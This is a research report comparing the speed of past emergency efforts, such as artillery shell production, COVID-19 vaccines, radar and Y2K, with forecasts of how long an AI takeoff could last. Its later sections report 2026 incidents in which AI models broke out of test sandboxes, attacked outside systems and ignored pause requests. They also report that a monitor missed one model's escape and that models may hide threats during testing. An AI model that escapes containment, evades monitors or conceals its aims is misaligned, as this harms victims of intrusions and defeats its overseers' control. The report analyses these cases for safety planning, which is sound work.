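In June 2025 the Army still expected to miss its goal by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), so a lack of money is not an obvious explanation for the delay.

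Metal shell bodies were the main shortage. The Army was counting on a new $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make 30,000 a month. General Dynamics, the contractor, proposed adapting machines designed for an older shell because they were available sooner than new ones. The Army accepted the risk and placed the order in November 2022 without inviting other bids. But the current shell is longer and heavier, and by March 2026 the plant had not made one acceptable body. General Dynamics now plans to replace the machinery and has agreed with the Army to spend its own money on finishing the plant, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

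The European Union was slower to decide. Nearly 13 months after Russia invaded Ukraine, on 20 March 2023, EU governments agreed on a plan for urgent ammunition deliveries, according to EUbusiness' *Act in Support of Ammunition Production* (2023). They promised Ukraine a million shells within a year and delivered them in November 2024, eight months late, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU’s ability to respond to a foreign invasion by 2030*. The EU also created a €500 million fund to expand ammunition production. The European Court of Auditors (2026) reports that officials chose the fund's 31 projects in March 2024, the month the million shells were due.

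European output then grew faster than American output. The EU produced 300,000 to 400,000 shells in 2022, according to the auditors' figures reported in Bursa's *ECA warns*. In February 2026, the EU's defense commissioner said annual production had passed two million, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That is at least a fivefold increase in four years, while American output grew about 2.6 times.

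The European figure may be too high. Elsa Court of the Kyiv Independent reported in 2024 on an investigation that found the EU's real capacity to be well below the official estimate, though the European Commission defended that estimate. In November 2026 the German arms maker Rheinmetall also lowered its goal from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). A factory it planned in Ukraine faces closure after more than two and a half years without producing a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

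### Eight conditions

The next table lists the conditions that people most often credit for speed. A case counts against a condition if the effort was slow despite having it or fast without it.

| Condition | Stage it mainly affects | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm or a clear deadline | Recognition | War production, BMEWS, lockdowns | MRAP, early Y2K work, DNS |
| One authority able to set priorities | Recognition and build | MRAP after Gates's order, war production from 1943 | DNS, European shells, US COVID-19 tests |
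| Head start | Build | MRAP, COVID-19 vaccines, smallpox in 1947 | American shells, US COVID-19 tests |
| Latent capacity | Build and coverage | MRAP, Y2K, remote work | US carmakers before 1942 |
| Work done in parallel | Build | COVID-19 vaccine trials, South Korean tests | American shells |
| Relaxed rules | Build | COVID-19 vaccine authorization, US tests after 29 February | Mesquite, Britain's priority lane for PPE |
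| Money before proof | Coverage | COVID-19 vaccines, MRAP, war plants | Mesquite, Emergent's vaccine plant |
| Public willingness | Coverage | Smallpox in 1947, lockdowns | DNS updates on home computers |

### What shortened the decision

The fall of France, Sputnik and the spread of COVID-19 all led governments to approve things they had been putting off. But visible harm did not always bring a quick decision. Insurgents in Iraq were carrying out more than 2,000 bomb attacks a month by June 2006, and Gates did not give his order until 11 months later. And when harm does speed up a decision, the threat has already arrived.

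A convincing demonstration to someone with the power to act seems to save a great deal of time. The DNS case shows that people can decide quickly even before any serious damage occurs. Kaminsky persuaded Vixie in less than a minute, because Vixie understood the software and could reach the people who had to fix it. The Daventry radar test persuaded Dowding, who controlled the research money. The Marines' MRAP request, by contrast, went through offices that could delay it without rejecting it. A convincing demonstration doesn't ensure a good decision, however. In 1976 President Ford approved swine flu vaccination for the whole country within two months of a single death.

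Deadlines helped people finish more than they prompted them to start. Federal agencies knew the Y2K date for years before they sped up their work. It also matters whether anyone can move the deadline. The Army postponed its shell target when production stalled, but agencies could not postpone the Y2K deadline.

A single authority can settle a dispute, but it may take just as long to decide. The British government had the legal power to close schools and workplaces throughout the 66 days before it advised people to keep apart. Gates's order helped the MRAP program mainly after the decision was made, by giving its suppliers' orders priority.

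### What shortened the building

The evidence is strongest for a head start, which let builders skip steps that were already finished. Every product in the table that took less than a year to build began from an existing design, technology or stockpile. Chain Home was the fastest of the efforts that had to turn a new invention into a working defense. It took 15 months, and its engineers had already spent ten months on research before the government approved the first stations.

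The American shell and testing failures show that having a design is not enough. The Army had made 155 mm shells for decades and the CDC knew how to design a test, but both had trouble making a known product reliably in large numbers. Emergent had the same trouble with vaccines that other factories were making successfully. The MRAP program, by contrast, had running production lines as well as designs.

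Latent capacity can fill that gap if it exists and its owners are willing to use it. Hacker counts the world's largest reserve of convertible commercial industry among the advantages that made the American effort of the 1940s possible. In 1941 American carmakers had factories and engineers but wanted to keep selling cars. Today there may be less commercial industry to convert. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025), a report by Pentagon advisers, explains that after the Cold War many companies that had served both civilian and military customers could not compete with specialized defense contractors.

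Parallel work protects against failure only when one project can replace another. Operation Warp Speed's six vaccines were substitutes, so the country still had vaccine even though two of them never won authorization. The Army, however, needed all four of its sources of shell bodies to reach its target. Mesquite was due to provide 30,000 a month and the other three 71,000, so when Mesquite failed, the Army could expect at most 71 percent of its target. It would have needed about 30,000 a month of spare capacity elsewhere to be as well protected as the vaccine program.

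Early funding mostly shortened the time to reach coverage, because stockpiling doses did not shorten the vaccine trials. Such funding also helps only if the product works. The Army's choice at Mesquite resembled Watson-Watt's preference for an imperfect radar that he could build at once, but Watson-Watt had tested the principle at Daventry before the government paid for the stations. Army officials described Mesquite as high-risk and had no proof that the adapted machines could make the newer shell.

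European artillery shell production is the best evidence that a fast buildup doesn't need a single authority. The US Army could place all its own orders, while the EU's 27 governments usually have to agree unanimously on defense. Yet Europe started later and increased its output more than the United States did. Central control may help most when projects compete for the same scarce supplies, as American factories did for copper in 1942. It helped less with the DNS patch, because each company could write its own. It did harm in the US testing failure, because most laboratories had to rely on one agency's kit.

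But several independent buyers do not guarantee speed, and the US Army may have had less central direction than it seems. In November 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements, according to Peck (2026), *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*.

Relaxing a rule helps when the rule is causing the delay. American laboratories that already had working tests benefited almost immediately when the FDA changed its policy. At Mesquite, skipping competitive bids probably saved weeks or months, but the delay came from the machines. Nobody knows whether another bidder would have offered a better plan.

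### What shortened coverage

Public willingness matters when each person has to act. It is probably one reason New York vaccinated people much faster in 1947 than in 1902, and a lack of it helped slow American vaccination in 2021 once doses were plentiful. Willingness matters much less when a few engineers can protect everyone else, as they did with radar and automatic updates to home computers.

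Public support can also matter before a government acts, because politicians hesitate to order what they think voters will refuse. Roosevelt faced that problem before Pearl Harbor. In 2020 many people started staying home before governments told them to, which suggests that some leaders may have underestimated what the public would accept.

### Research on crisis innovation

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have done the most systematic work on crash research programs. Their *Crisis Innovation* (2022) describes the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran American wartime research. The office began in June 1940 with eight people and grew to 1,500. It awarded more than 2,000 contracts to companies and universities, worth over $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars (Sampat and Gross 2021). The results included better radar, mass-produced penicillin and new malaria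 treatments.

OSRD asked the armed services which problems were most urgent, paid outside researchers to work on them, and stayed involved through testing and early manufacturing. It persuaded companies to take part by covering their overhead generously and often letting them keep patents, while the military received a free license. James Conant, one of its leaders, said the central problem was connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant, the factory and the battlefront. Mesquite and the CDC test both failed between design and reliable production.

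Gross and Sampat (2023) think OSRD is a better model for some problems than the Manhattan Project, which people who want a crash program often cite, because OSRD pursued dozens of projects at once. They suggest that the COVID-19 response might have benefited from the same breadth, since Operation Warp Speed worked on vaccines while dozens of other problems received no coordinated research effort. The failure of American COVID-19 testing is consistent with their argument.

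Gross and Sampat's research also supports the value of a head start. Conant wrote that a crisis program has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand", because there is no time to wait for basic science. Gross and Sampat are less certain about central control. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021) describes tradeoffs between setting priorities from the top and letting researchers propose them, and between concentrating money and spreading it widely.

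However, this work can't settle which conditions save time. It compares two large American efforts in detail, and its statistical results mainly concern what happened afterward. For example, regions that did a lot of OSRD research produced more inventions for decades. That is good evidence of lasting benefits, but it doesn't show whether another kind of organization would have delivered radar or penicillin sooner. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalizing too far from the war.

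### How much can these cases prove?

Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. The 13 efforts in the first table, American testing and the two shell programs make 16 cases. Even a perfect record of all 16 could not separate the effects of the eight conditions, and many of the dates are judgments.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A frightened government spends money early, relaxes rules and gives someone authority within the same few weeks. Operation Warp Speed had nearly all eight, so we can't tell from its success which ones it could have done without. The tasks vary in difficulty too. SAGE took 54 months to build and a DNS patch took 14 weeks, mainly because SAGE needed new computers and buildings, while the patch changed existing software.

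The sample also leaves out efforts that nobody started. The Marines' 1,169 MRAPs and the 1955 missile-warning radars are in the record only because officials later revived both ideas. Many warnings must have led to nothing, some because they were false and others because the threat never came. Including them would lengthen the typical recognition time, though not every ignored false alarm was a failure.

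A few cases can still disprove a strong claim. American shell production shows that money, an established design and simpler contracting do not guarantee speed, and the DNS patch shows that a fast effort doesn't need a central authority or a disaster.

Comparisons between similar efforts are more useful for judging causes, because such efforts differ from each other far less than a vaccine differs from a radar chain. The United States and South Korea authorized a test for the same virus on the same day, but South Korea used several private suppliers and was testing far more people a month later. Okuyama's comparison of three companies that worked on mRNA vaccines suggests that earlier research shortened development. The lighter MRAP of 2009 reached full production in about half the time of the original, which suggests that experienced suppliers help. The efforts in each comparison still differ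 in other ways.

By that standard, the evidence that a head start shortened the timelines is good, because both the comparisons and the sequence of steps support it. Using several interchangeable suppliers has moderate support, as does showing the evidence directly to someone who can act on it. The evidence for a single authority is mixed. The evidence for early money is good only when people have reason to think the product will work.

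## How long might an AI takeoff last, and which past efforts would fit inside it?

The typical past effort took 17 months to go from a warning to a decision and seven more to field a working defense. A ten-year takeoff would leave enough time for that, but a six-month one would end long before the decision. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, mostly because they disagree about what happens once AI does the research that improves AI.

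AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and find faults in the next model. If each new model is better at research than the last, it should help produce its successor sooner. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the loop into three stages in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the first, AI gets good enough at coding to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third, with human researchers obsolete, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The project calls an AI superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median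 professional.

### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

As AI gets better at research, the remaining research gets harder, because people and machines find the easy ideas first. Each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the one before if that ability grows faster than the difficulty, and more time if it grows more slowly.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the last. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, then take

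6 × (1 − *b*<sup>10</sup>) / (1 − *b*) months.

When *b* is exactly 1, they simply take 60 months.

| *b* | First five doublings | Last five doublings | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 months | 11 days | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 17 months | 3 months | 19 months |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 7 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 111 months | 13 years |

Small differences in *b* matter a great deal, and nobody has measured *b*. When *b* is below 1, most of the improvement comes near the end. If *b* is 0.8, for example, AI is 32 times better after 20 months and about 1,000 times better seven months later.

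The AI Futures Project applies this idea to "uplift", which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI's help than without it. The median assumptions in *AI 2027* gave a *b* of about 0.7. In the project's newer model the median is 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, so the doublings would slow down. The project is very unsure of this. The doublings sped up in 38 percent of its simulations, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The median changed mostly because the project lowered its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based the new estimate on how quickly past systems had moved through the human range on other measures.

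The full model also accounts for companies continuing to add computing power and AI continuing to get better at coding, so a *b* of 1.2 does not mean the project expects a 13-year takeoff.

### What would speed the loop up or hold it back

The argument for a fast takeoff starts from how quickly a company can add AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times a year and that models of a given ability get about ten times cheaper to run. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI did as much research as all of today's human researchers and the trend continued, total research effort would be about 13 times larger a year later.

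The trend can't continue forever. The paper estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs, probably within a decade. Even with better algorithms, it projects that effective training compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, will grow by a factor of about five a year over that decade, down from a recent rate of at least ten.

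More researchers also don't produce proportionally more progress if they have to wait for something else. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this point about coding. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 percent, of its former time, which is a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the overall speed. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions, and researchers can partly escape the limit by spending more time on whatever is slowing them down.

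Computing power is harder to get around, because most ideas in AI have to be tested by training a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes others. The AI Futures Project expects some shift toward research that needs fewer experiments when a company has a lot of AI labor and few chips. Outside computing, experiments can take longer. The Forethought paper predicts slower gains in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics, because clinical trials can't be run at computer speed.

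Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for a timescale of decades in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the essay at length and disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it, so slow adoption by institutions limits its effects even if research becomes arbitrarily fast. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement needed driving on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

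The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but the project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this argument, pointing out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

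The project's better argument is that AI companies can put a new model to work on their own research at once. A takeoff, as this report defines it, can happen even if AI spreads no further than the companies that build it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how soon hospitals or courts would change. How much time defenders have depends on the kind of danger. One group with a very capable model could attack the world's software, whereas a danger that depends on thousands of institutions trusting AI with decisions would probably develop more slowly.

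### The forecasts side by side

Forecasters use different start and end points for a takeoff, so their estimates can differ even when they expect the same course of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would become far more capable over weeks or hours. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded in 2018 that the effects would appear in the economy first. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model that split research into tasks and estimated how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of them to all of them.

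| Forecast | Starts when | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI can improve itself | AI is far beyond humans | Weeks or hours |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output begins a four-year doubling | World output doubles in one year | At least several years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | AI research effort matches human effort | A century's worth of new technology | Under 10 years |
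| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI can replace a company's coders | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | A new AI method exists | Institutions use it for important decisions | Decades |

The AI Futures Project's row gives the view of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters. With his settings, the model produced 26 percent and 43 percent, but he raised both numbers, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chipmaking and the wider economy, any of which could add computing power within a year or so.

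None of these figures deserves much confidence. The project says that only some of its settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares an eight-setting model with the AI Futures model, which has 33, and finds that changing just one of the 33 could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Those dates concern when a takeoff starts, and Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model even less to predict how long one lasts.

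### What 2026 added

A fair amount of evidence about takeoff speed appeared in 2026, and most of it suggested faster progress. Kokotajlo had written at the end of 2025 that he expected little such evidence in the coming year.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled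 out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

The estimate has weaknesses. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the scores. It also covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Still, the result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

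Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labor. Suppose better software and more computing power normally contribute equally to progress. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally and the company has no extra chips, tripling the rate of software progress takes 3<sup>2</sup>, or nine, times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because Anthropic has used up the easier ideas during several months of fast progress. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

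Cotra says that if that boost keeps compounding, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only one speed-up, and estimating *b* requires at least two doublings in a row, so the result is also consistent with a company's second doubling taking three times as long as its first. The result does weaken the view that shortages of chips or good ideas would prevent any large acceleration.

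OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and cover individual tasks. In September it said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main results:

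| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Agents' success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Each day, researchers were also running agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per person. Part of the improvement may have come from people learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed. Activity is also a poor measure of progress, and interviewees complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". In September, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' work. That is close to the AI Futures Project's second stage, which OpenAI has clearly not finished. But while staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2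 Astra.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October, and that AI helped to design them, generate training data and fix bugs.

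Both statements can be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend, if the remaining problems have become harder. Four releases in five weeks show how fast Google ships products, which is different from how fast its best model improves. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, because Google wrote it to assess risk, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing a successful run of products. Acceleration looks likely at Anthropic, plausible at OpenAI and unproven at Google.

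Companies can also slow a takeoff deliberately, though perhaps by less than they intend. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra models. The computing power going to Astra in the affected work fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved about 85 percent of what this freed to other models.

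### Which past efforts would have finished in time

The next table compares the recognition, build and coverage times given earlier in this report with takeoffs of four lengths. Each column assumes people have done a different amount of the work by the first day of the takeoff. Each cell adds to the ones above it. An effort counts as finished when it has protected most of the people or systems at risk.

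| Length of takeoff | Only a first warning | Decision already made | Working version already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | Smallpox vaccination, lockdown | Smallpox vaccination, lockdown, DNS patch |
| 1 year | Smallpox vaccination, lockdown, DNS patch | DNS patch | COVID-19 vaccines, perhaps MRAPs |
| 3 years | COVID-19 vaccines | COVID-19 vaccines, MRAPs, Y2K | War production, Chain Home, DEW Line, BMEWS |
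| 10 years | MRAPs, Y2K, war production, Chain Home, BMEWS, DEW Line | War production, Chain Home, DEW Line, BMEWS, SAGE | SAGE |

A one-month takeoff leaves time only for measures people can adopt with what they already have, such as a stored vaccine, a finished software update or an order to stay home. Even these would come too late if the first warning came on the day the takeoff began. After the first warning, New York took 48 days in 1947 to vaccinate half the city, by the official count, and England took about ten weeks to lock down in 2020.

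Within a year, software makers could repair a shared flaw and most users could install the fix. A physical product would reach only some of the people who needed it in that time, as COVID-19 vaccines did in the year after the virus's sequence appeared and MRAPs did in the year after Gates's order. Defenders might therefore accomplish a lot in a year if they could choose whom to protect first, such as hospitals or power companies.

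Three years is enough time to adapt an existing product and make it in large numbers, if someone decides to do so early. The MRAP and Y2K efforts would both fit within a three-year takeoff if the decision came before it began, but not if there had been only a warning by then. American war production would not fit in either case, because it took about 42 months to get from decision to coverage.

In a ten-year takeoff, a country could build new factories and national networks. The DEW Line would fit with about nine months to spare. SAGE took about 14 years and would fit only if the government had already decided to build it when the takeoff began. The planned switch to post-quantum cryptography would be finished in time for the most important civilian systems but, by the NSA's estimate, not for every national security system.

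Most of these efforts had a head start, so one that began from nothing would take longer. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine development on record took four years. At that pace, developing a COVID-19 vaccine alone would have taken longer than a three-year takeoff.

Comparing durations alone also makes the slower defenses look more feasible than they would be, because the threat would change much faster than it did in the past. The Forethought paper describes a scenario in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives in ten years instead of a hundred. At that pace, the eight years between the first Soviet atomic test and Sputnik would shrink to about ten months. Even if the takeoff lasted a decade, a radar network against bombers would be out of date before its builders had finished the first station.

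The danger could also come before the takeoff ends. In the 27-month takeoff in which each doubling lasts 0.8 times as long as the last, if leaders needed the typical 17 months to decide, AI would already be about 13 times better at research by then. More than six of the ten doublings would still be to come in the remaining ten months. A typical seven-month build would leave less than three months for coverage. In the 12-month takeoff, the decision would come five months after the takeoff had ended.

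Leaders can start deciding before the takeoff begins. If METR's assessment of November 2026 counts as a first credible warning, they are already using up recognition time. Deciding early would help most with defenses like the MRAP and Y2K efforts, which would then fit within a three-year takeoff rather than only a ten-year one.

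## Would the conditions behind past speed hold during an AI takeoff?

Those comparisons assume that defenders would work as fast during an AI takeoff as they did in earlier emergencies. They might not, because the fastest efforts usually had a head start, people who could act on a convincing warning, and factories or networks whose owners were willing to help. But defenders in a takeoff would also have AI that could do part of the work.

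### Would people recognize the danger?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had entered real computer systems during tests that were supposed to stay inside practice environments. The tests measure how well a model can break into computers, and companies usually run them without the safeguards they put on public versions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the largest case. In late May an internal team noticed a model reaching the internet and using an unauthorized message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. They fixed the faults they knew of, and testing resumed. From 9 to 13 July the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their test. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to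 start shutting down the tests, and the next day OpenAI linked its models to the attack.

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs and stopped its own cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January.

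| Count from | Count to | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices forbidden behavior, late May | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins, 9 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's earliest known incident, January | Anthropic stops its tests, 23 July | About 6 months |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Anthropic stops its tests, 23 July | 2 days |
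| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Six companies sign a White House accord, 29 September | 70 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Anthropic announces a waiting period for new models, 30 November | 132 days |

If the late-May observation was the first credible warning, OpenAI's recognition time was about eight weeks. Anthropic's was two days. Both are far below the 17-month median for past efforts. The companies owned the systems they had to shut down, so they needed nobody's permission. But OpenAI's delay had the same cause as the Marines' delay over the MRAP: people inside the organization had the warning, but it did not reach those who could act on it.

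These cases give some reason for optimism about future warnings. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one company's disclosure prompted another to check its own records.

However, people who agree that something went wrong may disagree about what it was. On 30 July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). The models had been told that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they often treated real systems as part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic revised that judgment because it now thought the models had been biased toward concluding that their surroundings were simulated, and reckless in pursuing their task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

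Anthropic had the full records and still needed 48 days from the start of its search to reach that view. Legislators, who have less evidence and expertise, would probably need longer. The harm was also hard to see, unlike the harm from the bombs in Iraq. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

### Could a dangerous AI hide or strike first?

Unlike a calendar date or a virus, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers never intended, might deliberately hide the threat it poses. It might behave well in tests and wait until it could act without being stopped. The first clear warning and the main damage could then arrive together, leaving no time to build defenses.

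Some of the 2026 evidence supports this worry. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's records after the fact and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterward, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. OpenAI's models adapted quickly, whereas insurgents in Iraq took months to respond to better armor. Rebuilding the affected system erased the models' message board, but they had made another by 8 July, the day the rebuilding was complete.

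The usual reply is that the first dangerous systems may be weak, easy to detect or divided among themselves, so people could learn from them. The summer's incidents also support this view. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. OpenAI's models got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. Some kept going for days because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade the test. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the task. One of them stopped on its own when it realized its target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the same situation.

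This reply is convincing for the models of 2026, but one problem with relying on it later is that the record contains only the incidents somebody found. Anthropic's first search missed one, and it then scanned about 481 million transcripts for others. It found none as serious, which is reassuring about careless behavior but less so about skillful concealment.

The period in which AI is capable enough to frighten people but too weak to defeat them may also be short. Suppose it lasts for two doublings of AI's research ability in the 27-month takeoff described earlier. People would have 10.8 months to respond if those were the first two doublings, but about 1.8 months if they were the ninth and tenth. A warning from a weak system is therefore much more useful the earlier it comes in a takeoff.

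### What AI labor could speed up

AI could be the largest source of latent capacity that defenders have ever had. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. A company could also run many copies of a model to try several defenses in parallel. AI would have helped most with work like the Y2K repair, in which programmers had to find, rewrite and test old code.

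AI companies can also move engineers from product work to defenses, whereas the carmakers of 1941 kept building cars even though their engineers had useful skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in April, the company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

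After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its internal cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest ones into stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. The tests were running again by 31 August, at most 39 days after the pause began. That is a very short build time, but Anthropic controlled the systems it was changing. Fixes come much more slowly when it reports flaws in other people's software, as the backlog described earlier shows.

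Outside software, AI would have less to speed up. Moderna settled on its vaccine design three days after scientists published the virus's sequence, so faster design could have saved at most three days. The trials still had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Faster design also would not have cleared the Arctic ice for the DEW Line's ships or fixed the machines that were supposed to make shell bodies.

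Kwa's arithmetic about coding also applies to defenses. Suppose AI makes design, coding and analysis ten times faster and changes nothing else. If those tasks make up a hypothetical 80 percent of the build time, a 22-month software repair would take about six months. If they make up 10 percent, a seven-month vaccine build would still take more than six months.

The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry, where it may need robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help with planning and bureaucracy. That seems right for some approvals. In 2020 one vaccine company cut a review from six months to three weeks without AI, and good AI might cut it further. But AI could not shorten the two months for which regulators wanted to observe vaccinated people, unless the regulators accepted a different kind of evidence.

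People's thinking is harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders understand the evidence sooner, but leaders would still have to agree with each other, and elections and legislatures follow fixed schedules.

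The paper therefore recommends giving institutions a head start. Governments could test AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, and remove rules that would needlessly stop them from using advanced AI later. The paper argues that leaving everything to future AI would not work, because some dangers will arrive before people have an AI they can trust to handle them.

### Could defenders trust their AI?

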